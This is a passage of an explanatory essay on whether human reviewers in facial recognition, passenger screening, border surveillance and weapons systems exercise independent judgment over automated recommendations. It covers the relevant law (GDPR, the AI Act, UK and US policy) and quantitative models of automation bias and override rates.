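# The human's last word in automated security systems and the assumption of independent judgment

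## What it means for a person to have the last word

Police forces, border agencies, air-defence crews, airport screeners and computer-security teams all use software that raises alerts, reports matches, scores risks or proposes actions. The organisations that run it often assure the public that the software only recommends and a person decides. This is the last-word principle. Each alert, match, score or proposed action is an automated recommendation. A person overrides a recommendation by making a final decision that departs from it, and the override rate is the share of recommendations that people reject or change. The principle protects the public only if the person can tell whether a recommendation is right and is free to act on that judgment.

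One short encounter involving live facial recognition shows all the parts. Cameras scan faces in a public place, and software compares them with a watchlist, a set of pictures of people the police are looking for. On 23 February 2024 the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, used these cameras near London Bridge. Shaun Thompson, a community worker, was leaving the station after a volunteer shift when officers pulled him aside and told him he was a "wanted man", as Ball (2026) recounts in *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute*. The software had matched Thompson to a picture of his brother. Officers questioned him, asked him for proof of identity, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints, according to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026). They had doubts about the match but questioned him anyway, according to a barristers'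 summary of the same judgment, 25 Bedford Row's *The Use of Facial Recognition Technology in London*.

Thompson and the director of a civil liberties group took the force to court and lost in April 2026. According to *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026), their claim concerned how much freedom the force's written policy gives officers to choose whom to look for and where. The judges did not have to consider how well officers check a match.

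### From the camera to the stop

The British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), written for a trial on the railways, sets out the steps that lead to a stop. A senior officer authorises the deployment, and staff load a watchlist. As people walk past, the software turns each usable face into a set of numbers, compares it with the watchlist and produces similarity scores. When a score passes a preset threshold, an alert appears on a screen with the passer-by's picture and the one from the watchlist. An operator reviews the alert, and an "engagement officer" then makes the final decision whether to respond, allowing for things like dim light or a head covering. The force calls this human review "adjudication", and the UK's Immigration Enforcement defines the word the same way. Officers may then stop the person, question them and perhaps arrest them, but the alert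 alone is not sufficient grounds for an arrest.

"The person decides" covers several decisions. A document published by the UK Parliament separates them into whether the alert is reasonable, whether to approach the person flagged, and what to do after that. An officer who doubts the match can still stop that person.

This arrangement puts a human in the loop, meaning that nothing happens to the passer-by until an officer approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless somebody stops it. An air-defence battery in automatic mode, for example, fires at whatever its software classifies as an incoming missile while the crew watches. Inattention therefore has opposite effects in the two arrangements, since an officer who misses an alert lets a wanted man walk by, while a crew member who looks away lets the battery fire.

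Even in facial recognition, the officer reviews only the matches. When the software finds no match, it immediately deletes the biometric data and the person walks on, without anyone checking whether they were wanted.

### What reaches the officer

A good deal is settled before the officer looks at anything. Under the Metropolitan Police policy, Page notes, staff lay a grid of hexagons over London, score each one on three years of crime data, and treat the top quarter in each local command's territory as crime hotspots. Other rules fix who can go on the watchlist. Then the software makes its own, much larger cut. On 1 July 2026 the force had cameras at London Bridge again, and the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) gives the figures: about 28,000 faces in five hours, a watchlist of 18,251 people, and eight alerts. The officers' judgment covered those eight. (Six of the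 eight led to no action, but these were not six overrides, since the force counted every one of the alerts as a true match.)

The officer also does not choose the order of the cases. Live alerts come as people walk past, and the operator must review each one quickly because the subject is moving away. In the retrospective searches that police run, an investigator submits a still picture of an unknown suspect. The Metropolitan Police system then returns possible matches in ranked order with their similarity scores, so the reviewer knows which candidate the software scored highest before studying the faces.

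The officer starts with the same two images the software used. A UK government guide, *Police use of facial recognition*, describes the officer's job as comparing them and deciding whether they match. The software has just made that comparison. It alerts the officer only when it scores two faces as alike, so the false alerts that reach the officer show look-alikes, such as brothers, rather than obvious mismatches.

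The alert may also change how the officer sees the person in the street. Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion* describes a growing body of research suggesting that it does, and that this undermines the human safeguard. For example, reluctance to give fingerprints looks different to an officer who has just read that the man is wanted.

### Formal and effective authority

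One person can have the right to decide while another has real control over what happens. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modeled this for companies in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). In their model, a boss has the right to choose among projects and a subordinate can propose one. At first neither knows which projects are good, some would be disastrous, and finding out takes effort. If the boss makes the effort, she chooses for herself. If she doesn't, she does best to accept the subordinate's proposal, as long as their interests are close enough, because choosing without information could be much worse. She keeps formal authority throughout, but whoever has the information has what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

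If the boss in the model is an officer and the subordinate is software, rubber-stamping, which means approving recommendations without examining the case, need not be laziness. When the software is nearly always right and checking takes time, approving without looking can be the sensible choice in each individual case, but the officer then has the last word only formally.

To have effective authority, an officer needs information, enough time, and the freedom to say no without being penalized. Under the British Transport Police policy, an alert "should not automatically lead to engagement", but officers are "generally expected to engage" if the review and a risk assessment support it. On a fair reading, this expectation applies only after the officer's own review has supported the alert. Thompson's stop, which took place under an older policy of a different force, is harder to reconcile with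 the principle. The officers may have given their doubt little weight against the alert, or they may have been responding to that doubt by asking questions, as officers should. But by the time they threatened arrest, the burden was on Thompson to disprove the match.

### Three things called independence

Defenders of the last-word principle tend to assume that the person's judgment is independent of the machine's. Independence can mean three different things, and variations on the Thompson case show that an arrangement can have any two without the third.

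Separate evidence means that the person knows something the recommendation did not draw on. Suppose an officer compares the two pictures and writes down "same man" or "different men" before the software's result appears. Suppose also that she and the software make mistakes on different pairs, because beards and haircuts mislead her while poor light degrades the software's scores. She still has no separate evidence, because her judgment and the software's result are based on the same two pictures. If somebody filed the watchlist picture under the wrong name, neither would reveal the mistake.

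Separate order means that the person forms a judgment before seeing the recommendation. It is missing when the alert sounds and the officer then asks for a passport. The passport is new evidence, and the officer's mistakes in checking it, such as accepting a good forgery, differ from the software's, such as confusing brothers. Still, he has known the machine's answer from the start and interprets everything Thompson tells him with that answer in mind.

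A person's errors are separate from the machine's when they occur on different cases. An officer who once arrested Thompson's brother might spot Thompson in the crowd and mistake him for his brother. A moment later, the system raises an alert on him too. Their agreement is very weak confirmation, even though she judged first and from her own memory, because the same family resemblance caused both mistakes.

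A person can catch a machine's mistake only if they don't make the same one, so separate errors matter most. Separate evidence and separate order matter mainly as ways to get them. A police force can arrange separate evidence and order by changing how the work is done, but it cannot guarantee separate errors. It can only check for them by comparing the person's answers with the machine's on cases where the correct answer is known.

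### Trusting too much and trusting too little

Automation bias is relying on a machine more than the available evidence warrants. Following its wrong advice is an error of commission, such as detaining the wrong brother because of an alert. Missing something it failed to flag is an error of omission. For example, an officer who used to search the crowd for faces from the morning briefing now watches a screen instead, and misses a wanted man who passes a few feet away without setting off an alert.

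The clause about evidence matters because an officer who stops Thompson when he really does resemble the picture has made a mistake, but may have weighed the evidence well. To show bias, a researcher needs a comparison, usually with people who do the same task without the machine. Omissions are especially hard to count in the field. In *Just saying…*, a commentary on the Thompson judgment, Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues point out that police routinely delete the watchlist after an operation, so nobody can check later whether the system missed anyone.

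The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's correct advice because it comes from a machine. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015. In their experiments, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. Correcting one failing can easily worsen the other. For example, officers who hear only about wrongful stops may start dismissing correct alerts.

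### Telling cases apart

A false positive is an alert or match that is wrong, and its rate can be measured against either the number of faces scanned or the number of alerts. At Harlesden in north-west London on 9 April 2026, the Metropolitan Police counted about 6,000 faces and nine alerts, one of them false. That is 0.016% of the faces and 11% of the alerts. The first figure matters to people walking past, while the second matters to the officer who sees the alerts. The British Transport Police policy suggests that in most settings false alerts should stay at or below one for every thousand people scanned. A system at that limit would have produced six false alerts at Harlesden alongside the eight true ones, so more than 40% of the alerts shown to an officer would have been wrong.

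Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more wanted people through. The Metropolitan Police used 0.64 throughout these deployments. The threshold can also affect who is most exposed to mistakes. Oswald and colleagues cite a 2023 laboratory evaluation that found no statistically significant differences by race or gender at 0.6, but racial bias at lower thresholds.

People also have something like a threshold, which psychologists call the response criterion. It is the amount of evidence someone requires before saying yes. Psychologists distinguish it from detection sensitivity, or d-prime, which is how well the person tells real cases from false ones. If ten of a hundred alerts are false, an officer who tosses a coin over each will reject about five of the false alerts and 45 of the correct ones. That officer has an override rate of 50% and a sensitivity of zero. A colleague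 who is good at comparing faces might reject eight false alerts and five correct ones. If her criterion became stricter while her sensitivity stayed the same, she might reject nine false alerts and eleven correct ones. So a high override rate doesn't prove good judgment, and neither does a rise in the number of errors caught, unless one also knows how many correct alerts were rejected.

Field records make this hard to work out. The British Transport Police call an alert a "false alert" when the operator judges that the two pictures show different people, even if no officer speaks to the passer-by. If the operator is wrong, a wanted person goes free and the statistics record the mistake as the machine's.

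### The cases that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, argued that designers automate because they regard people as unreliable, then leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator must also watch the system and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, so someone who has mostly watched for months takes over out of practice, when abnormal conditions call for more skill than usual. People are also bad at watching for rare faults. And if the computer got the job because it weighs more information faster than a person can, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator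 training.

The argument applies to facial recognition, though not completely. From January to the first week of September 2026, the Metropolitan Police listed thirteen confirmed false alerts in more than two hundred deployments. An officer could work a dozen deployments without encountering one. Unlike Bainbridge's plant operator, the officer still practises comparing faces on every alert. But the officer rarely practises recognising a false match, which will probably involve two people who look very much alike. How often does the person notice and overrule the machine when it is wrong, and how much of its correct advice does the person reject?

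## What laws and official policies assume about the person who decides

Lawmakers usually base requirements on whether a person took part in a decision, and they rarely require anyone to measure how often an officer catches a machine's mistakes. An organisation in the European Union needs a special legal ground to leave a serious decision entirely to software. A US federal agency that can point to a human reviewer may avoid safeguards that would otherwise apply. The rules differ widely on how much a person must do for their involvement to count.

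### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly serious way. An organisation can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

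Because Article 22 covers only decisions made *solely* by machine, an organisation might try to escape it by having a clerk sign off each result. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU privacy regulators, said in guidelines it completed in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the software's result without influencing it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

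That is a test of real influence, but an inspector can check some parts of it much more easily than others. A job description shows authority and a training record shows some competence, but an officer with both may still approve everything. The guidelines also allow the reviewer to see the machine's answer first. A reviewer who considers all the relevant data can find separate evidence only if it includes something the software didn't use.

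The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers call the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the rest, citing trade secrecy. It said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

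A German court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score is too low. The CJEU held that, on those facts, producing the score is itself an automated decision because the bank "draws strongly" on it. The score is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally lacked the information to explain it. The bank had formal authority over the loan, but the agency held much of the effective authority.

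The ruling makes it harder to avoid the rules by pointing to a human decider, but it can still be hard to prove whether that person exercised independent judgment. Suppose the staff of one bank study every application and nearly always agree with the score, while the staff of another never open the files. Both banks will refuse almost everyone with a low score. To tell them apart, a court would need to know what the staff looked at, and preferably how they handled applications that the agency had scored wrongly.

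Police work against crime is covered by a 2016 EU directive rather than the GDPR. Article 11 of the directive similarly bans solely automated decisions unless national law allows them and provides safeguards. Someone stopped because of a face match could argue, as in the SCHUFA case, that the alert was the real decision. They would have to show that officers nearly always act on alerts and that the stop affected them seriously enough for the ban to apply.

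### Passenger records and the content of a review

European rules on air travel are more specific about what the reviewer does. Airlines send booking details, known as passenger name records, to a national police or security unit, whose software compares them with databases and with profiles of suspicious travel. *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains that under the EU directive on these records, a person must review every match individually "by non-automated means". Authorities may not rely on the automated result alone to make a decision that seriously harms a passenger.

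A Belgian human rights group challenged the system, and in 2022 the Court of Justice upheld the directive but read it narrowly (case C-817/19). Member states must lay down "in a clear and precise manner, objective review criteria" that staff can use to verify a match, according to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the ruling. Staff must check whether the match points to somebody who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated processing discriminates. The judges ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review, partly because nobody might be able to work out why such a system had flagged a passenger, which would leave the passenger with little to contest in court.

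This comes closer than Article 22 to describing a job a person could do well or badly, because an auditor can compare a reviewer's file with the written criteria. The review also matters a great deal in practice. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, a campaign group's response to the ruling, cites European Commission figures that five in six people flagged are flagged wrongly.

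Clear criteria don't guarantee, however, that the reviewer's errors will be independent of the software's. If the software flags anyone who pays cash for a one-way ticket, and the reviewer's checklist includes cash payment and one-way travel, the reviewer will confirm every such match and add nothing. If the software has instead matched a passenger's name to a wanted person's, and the reviewer compares their dates of birth, the check can catch a mistake. Both procedures are objective and precise, so the value of the review depends on whether the people who write the criteria choose evidence that the software has not already used.

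### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to systems the law classes as high-risk, including many used in policing and border control. The European Commission's *Article 14*, as consolidated in July 2026, requires the companies that supply these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The supplier must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

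The AI Act appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, according to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. They doubt that the drafters were right to give the supplier the duty to help operators stay aware of automation bias. The supplier controls the screen layout and the instructions. But tiredness, workload and whether anyone holds the operator responsible for the outcome also affect the bias, and these depend largely on the organisation that uses the system. That organisation must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but Article 14 does not require it to help them stay aware of the bias.

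A supplier might then treat the duty as one of giving notice. A login-screen warning telling operators not to trust the system too much would arguably be enough. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the article should instead require measures that reduce the bias. They also see a risk of algorithm aversion, because a supplier worried about compliance could design a system that leads operators to doubt its correct results.

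Enforcement will be difficult under either reading. One bad decision does not show automation bias, so an inspector would need a series of decisions and the correct answer to each. For many decisions, nobody knows the correct answer. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) similarly argues that inspectors cannot easily use traditional compliance tests to establish whether oversight is effective. Checking that a system has a stop button is far easier than finding out whether anyone would press it at the right moment.

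The most concrete requirement concerns remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The requirement does not apply to an airport gate that only checks a traveller's face against their own passport.

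It is unclear how independent the two checks must be. Article 14 does not forbid showing both people the machine's answer, or showing the second person what the first concluded. Under the Act's preamble, one of the two may be the system's operator, and an automatic log of both checks could be enough. The rule requires a second opinion but not separate evidence, and two officers who compare the same photographs of two brothers may well make the same mistake.

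The two-person rule also has a broad exemption. It does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are the fields in which a mistaken identification can lead most directly to detention. Even if a state drops the second reviewer, it must keep the first, because other articles of the Act prohibit police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of a remote identification system.

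Article 14 does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council postponed them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, policing and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. A system already in use on the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force that starts using a face-recognition system in November 2027 and doesn't change its design could run it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applied.

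One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding requirement. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers how suppliers manage quality, so they still have no official standard for effective oversight.

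### Two British answers

British judges have considered whether a human check can make up for not knowing how well the software works. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police over its early use of live facial recognition, and the Court of Appeal ruled largely in his favour in August 2020. One of his arguments relied on the equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions may discriminate. The force had never satisfied itself that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias, and the manufacturer would not release details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality.

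The force pointed out that officers reviewed every match before anyone acted on it. The judges accepted this as an important safeguard but found that it did not satisfy the duty. The duty governs how a public body reaches its decisions, so the force had to investigate the risk of bias whatever happened to individual matches. The judges added that people are also known to make mistakes when identifying others. English judges have long warned juries about this in cases that depend on eyewitnesses.

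The *Bridges* judges had no figures on how well the officers performed, and they declined to assume that the officers would catch the software's mistakes. The force therefore had to investigate the software. Six years later, in Shaun Thompson's case, the High Court did not have to revisit the question.

Parliament has since changed the general rules on automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on the subject took effect in February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of software to evaluate or predict things about a person. "Meaningful" seems to rule out rubber-stamping, but the Act does not define it. Ministers can make regulations declaring that particular kinds of involvement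 are or are not meaningful, so they could in principle approve fairly cursory review.

The Act also makes the label less important for many decisions. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they inform the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules remain for sensitive information, including biometric data used to identify someone, so it still matters whether a person was meaningfully involved in a serious decision based on a face match. Police can withhold the usual safeguards where necessary, for example to protect an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. By then the decision may already have taken effect, and the reviewer will know what it was.

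### Homeland Security and the "principal basis"

In the United States, a reviewer's presence can determine whether safeguards apply. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. The strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency must assess the system's likely effects, train the people who use it, and give those affected a way to appeal, although its chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements.

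The Department of Homeland Security, which runs immigration enforcement and border control, listed several tools as not high-impact, although the memorandum presumes that such tools are. Froude (2026) reports in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that the department justified this in its public inventory of AI uses by stating that it did not fully rely on the tools' outputs when making decisions or taking action. Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward writing in a personal capacity, calls this a loophole.

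One of the tools is the Autonomous Surveillance Tower, made by the defence company Anduril. Its software scans camera images of the border for people, vehicles and animals, determines whether something is likely to be a person, and alerts border agents. In the inventory, the department reasons that the software "merely alerts" agents when it detects something it has been trained to recognise. On this view, the agents decide what to do.

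Froude makes two objections. The general one is that people cannot review an output independently once they have seen it, because it becomes part of the basis for whatever they do next. She states this too strongly. A recommendation may influence people without stopping them from rejecting it, and researchers can measure how much it influences them.

Her objection to the tower itself is more convincing. Agents cannot watch the whole border, so the software determines what comes to their attention and where they go. An agent who looks at the picture can easily tell a person from a cow and will probably catch most false alerts of that sort. But the agent will never see a picture of someone the software failed to flag.

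The department could reasonably answer that border agents have long responded to buried sensors that detect footsteps, and few people would call a sensor the principal basis for an arrest. An agent who arrives at the scene still has to find out who is there and whether they have broken the law. The tower's alert is very plausibly a principal basis for the decision to send armed agents to a particular spot, but much less plausibly one for any arrest that follows. Froude argues that the encounter alone can seriously affect a migrant's rights and safety, which would bring the decision to send agents within the memorandum's definition.

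The broader reason, that the agency does not *fully* rely on its tools, is weaker. The memorandum refers to "a" principal basis, so an output can be a principal basis without being the only one. If partial reliance were enough to exempt a tool, almost any system with a reviewer would qualify. The result is also somewhat circular, because the department cites human review as a reason why the high-impact safeguards do not apply, and one of those safeguards is adequate training for the reviewers.

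### Weapons and "appropriate" judgment

The AI Act does not cover military systems. The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It does not require a person to approve every shot. In a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations, the US government explained that the appropriate level can vary with the weapon, the situation and even the function within a weapon. A commander may exercise judgment by deciding where and when to switch a system on.

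The directive also requires realistic testing, operator training, and controls that a trained operator can readily understand. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. But the directive exempts some weapons from this review, partly because they have a human on the loop who supervises them. These include weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden or overwhelming missile attacks, which leave the crew very little time to notice a mistake and intervene. There is a case for the exemption, since these weapons target missiles and other equipment, and waiting for approval could get the crew killed. But the need to act quickly is no reason to think that the crew will catch the system's errors.

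Government experts meeting under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have been working on a text about autonomous weapons. Drafts from 2025 call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and include measures to reduce automation bias among operators. Like the AI Act, the drafts name the problem, but they leave each state to work out which measures reduce the bias and how to tell whether they work.

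### Do oversight rules make bad systems acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 policies on human oversight. Some restricted decisions made solely by algorithms, some emphasized that officials could depart from the algorithm's advice, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. Green argued that these policies share the assumption that people can reliably judge an algorithm's output and correct its mistakes, and that research contradicts it.

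If the assumption of independent judgment is false, these policies could do harm as well as fail to help. An agency might hesitate to buy a face-recognition system it knows is unreliable. Once a rule requires an officer to check each match, the agency can buy the system anyway and the public will worry less. When something goes wrong, the supplier can point out that its product only gives advice, and the agency can blame the officer. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone". The operator protects the organisation and its technology by taking the blame, much as the front of a car protects the people inside by crumpling.

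Defenders of human decision-makers can accept that people are poor at spotting a machine's errors and still want a named person in charge, because that person can be answerable for what they do. In English law, for example, an arresting officer must personally suspect the individual on reasonable grounds, and the House of Lords held in *O'Hara* (1997) that a superior's order alone does not supply those grounds. The officer may rely on information from others, but a court can ask what that information was and whether it justified the arrest. If no officer had to form a suspicion, the person arrested would have nobody to question about it. A named decision-maker also gives that person someone to send an appeal to, and perhaps new evidence such as a passport.

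This is a good argument for keeping a person involved, but it supports less than agencies often claim. An appeal helps only people who know that a machine flagged them and can find out why. In the passenger-records case, as *A Directive altered beyond recognition* notes, the Court of Justice held that people must be able to decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether to go to court. An appeal also comes too late to prevent a wrongful stop or a mistaken missile launch. Above all, accountability after a mistake is no reason to relax the precautions against making it. Green's criticism therefore applies most strongly to Homeland Security's classifications, where review by a person helps to remove other protections. It applies much less to the *Bridges* ruling, in which the judges refused to let a human check replace an investigation of the software.

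Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the people overseeing it can do what the policy expects. The public could then examine and approve the case. For the surveillance towers, the department would have to test how often agents reject false alerts and how many people the software misses before citing human review as a safeguard.

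## Mathematical models of a person checking a machine

An agency that tests its officers on false alerts, as Green proposes, needs to know how often a good officer would overrule the machine. That rate is sometimes close to zero, and it depends on how accurate the officer and the machine are, whether they make the same mistakes, and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### When an override is rational

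Suppose software sorts pairs of photographs into "same person" and "different people" and is right 95% of the time. An officer doing the same task is right 80% of the time. Half the pairs show the same person, and the officer is no more likely to make a mistake on pairs the software gets wrong than on other pairs.

Out of 1,000 pairs, the software and the officer will disagree on about 230. The software is right in 190 of these, because it gets 950 pairs right and the officer misjudges a fifth of them. The officer is right in the other 40. So when they disagree, the software is right about 83% of the time (190 out of 230), and an officer who knows only these averages should defer to it.

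When an officer who is right 80% of the time disagrees with software that is right 95% of the time, she should always yield. The pair will then be right 95% of the time, the same as the software alone. If she always insisted on her own answer, they would be right 80% of the time. An officer who always yields here is weighing the evidence correctly, but her veto does not make the pair more accurate than the software.

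The exception is a case in which the officer's evidence is unusually strong. The software's record gives odds of 19 to 1 in favour of its answer, while her judgment on an average pair gives odds of only 4 to 1. She is justified in believing the opposite only if her own evidence in this case favours it by more than 19 to 1, which means that without the software she would be justified in being more than 95% sure.

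Her decision should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be, as well as on how likely the software is to be right. If wrongly detaining someone is five times as bad as letting a wanted person go, she should not detain anyone on a disputed match, even though the software is probably right, because the odds in its favour are 190 to 40, slightly less than five to one.

The assumption that half the pairs match also matters a great deal. If one passer-by in 1,000 were on the watchlist, and the software were still right 95% of the time both for people on the list and for people off it, it would raise about 51 alerts for every 1,000 people, and only one would be correct. An alert that the officer agreed with would still have only a 7% chance of being right. Police forces use stricter thresholds to avoid this, but an officer deciding whether to defer to the software still needs to know how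 often its alerts are wrong, rather than how often it is wrong across all the faces it scans.

### Separate information and shared mistakes

An officer will rarely get evidence as strong as 19 to 1 by looking harder at the same two photographs, but she might get it from a passport. Suppose that in a fifth of cases she can check a document and is then right 99% of the time. In the rest she is right about 75% of the time, so her average is still 80%. If she overrides only when she has a document, she will do so about 12 times in 1,000 cases and be right in about ten of them. The pair's mistakes fall from 50 to 42. She is then using her information as well as anyone could, with an override rate of about 1%.

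Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick (1985), in *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems*, tested the value of separate information in a small experiment for the US Army. Volunteers with no experience of air defence identified simulated aircraft as friendly or hostile. The computer used four of the five useful cues, and the volunteers had to work out the fifth themselves. When few aircraft were approaching, every arrangement that involved a person beat the computer alone. When there were many, the full benefit remained only if the computer picked out the aircraft with conflicting cues and directed the person to them. Letting people reverse any decision was not enough, presumably because they had no time to find the decisions worth reversing.

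Shared mistakes reduce the value of a veto. Throughout the table, the software gets 50 of every 1,000 pairs wrong and the officer gets 200 wrong, and only the number of pairs both get wrong changes.

| Mistakes both make | Software's mistakes that the officer gets right | Disagreements | Software right when they disagree | Answer right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 250 | 80% | 100% |
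| 10 (independent errors) | 40 | 230 | 83% | 98.7% |
| 30 | 20 | 190 | 89% | 96.3% |
| 50 | 0 | 150 | 100% | 94.1% |

The software is right in most of the disagreements in every row, so even an officer who never shares its mistakes should usually defer to it. But the number of its mistakes she could catch falls from all 50 to none down the table. In the bottom row, the two are right 94.1% of the time when they agree, which is less often than the software is right overall, so her agreement should slightly lower confidence in the software's answer.

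The two accuracy figures aren't enough to determine which row describes a particular police force, but face matching probably belongs towards the bottom of the table, because the false alerts that reach an officer show look-alikes.

### How much evidence to demand after an alert

Signal detection theory, the source of the terms "sensitivity" and "response criterion", allows for the fact that evidence usually comes in degrees. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, used it to model an operator and an automatic alarm as two detectors watching noisy, partly correlated channels. In the same year, Robinson and Sorkin worked out that a rational operator uses two criteria, needing less evidence to respond after an alert than when there is none.

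An experiment in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) shows how large the difference should be. Students acted as factory inspectors, judging whether rectangles on a screen were defective. Defective rectangles tended to be longer than intact ones, but the lengths overlapped. A warning light turned red for a suspected defect and green otherwise. The better of the two versions tested correctly classified about 87% of the defective items and 87% of the intact ones. Given the payoffs and the number of defects, an inspector without a light should reject any item whose length was more likely for a defective item than for an intact one.

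The better light turns red about seven times as often for a defective item as for an intact one. After a red light, the inspector should therefore reject the item unless its length is at least seven times as likely for an intact item as for a defective one. After a green light, she should accept it unless its length is at least seven times as likely for a defective item as for an intact one. The inspector should thus defer to the light to some extent, and how much depends on the light's reliability.

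An inspector who relies on the light exactly as much as the evidence warrants shows no automation bias, yet she can still miss most of its mistakes. With a sensitivity (d-prime) of 1, she would be right about 69% of the time without the light. She seldom sees a rectangle long or short enough to outweigh odds of seven to one in the light's favor. Even if she weighs the light and her own observation optimally, she will catch only about 7% of the light's mistakes.

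In practice, people combine their own evidence with a machine's quite badly. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) summarises earlier research suggesting that they move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) asked people to judge whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. They compared the results with seven models of how two decision-makers might combine their judgments, including one in which the person settles every disagreement by tossing a coin. (In the photograph example, tossing a coin would make the pair right 87.5% of the time, well below the software alone.) People's performance came closest to the two least efficient models and fell well short of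 the ideal.

Bartlett and McCarley also doubt that people keep two criteria. Anyone who tends to agree with an aid, for whatever reason, will look more willing to say yes after the aid says yes. The theory is therefore safer as a standard for what people should do than as a description of how they decide.

Sorkin and Woods also pointed out that engineers usually set an alarm's threshold to get the best results from the alarm alone, but this does not give the best results from alarm and operator together. The right setting depends on the operator's workload. A more sensitive alarm misses less but gives more false alerts. An operator with time to spare can weed these out, while a busy one may start ignoring the alarm.

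### A measure of the person's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to put a number on how much a person contributes. They define the person's responsibility as

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X)

where X is the person's choice and Y is the machine's classification. H stands for entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it. To calculate it, one multiplies each outcome's probability p by −log₂ p and adds up the results. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certainty has an entropy of 0.

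H(X) is an outsider's uncertainty about what the person will decide, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after the outsider sees the machine's output. The ratio is 0 if the output always reveals the person's decision and 1 if it reveals nothing about it.

Suppose the software reports a match in half of all cases, and the officer overrides 5% of its matches and 5% of its non-matches. Her decisions also split evenly, so H(X) is 1 bit. An outsider who has seen the software's result can predict her decision with 95% confidence. The remaining uncertainty is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29 bits, so Resp is about 0.29. This does not mean that she decided 29% of the cases. If she overrode 1% of each, Resp would be 0.08, and at 20% it would be 0.72.

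The formula itself needs only a record of decisions and a pattern that stays stable over time. To *predict* the value from the abilities of the person and the machine, Douer and Meyer assume a good deal more:

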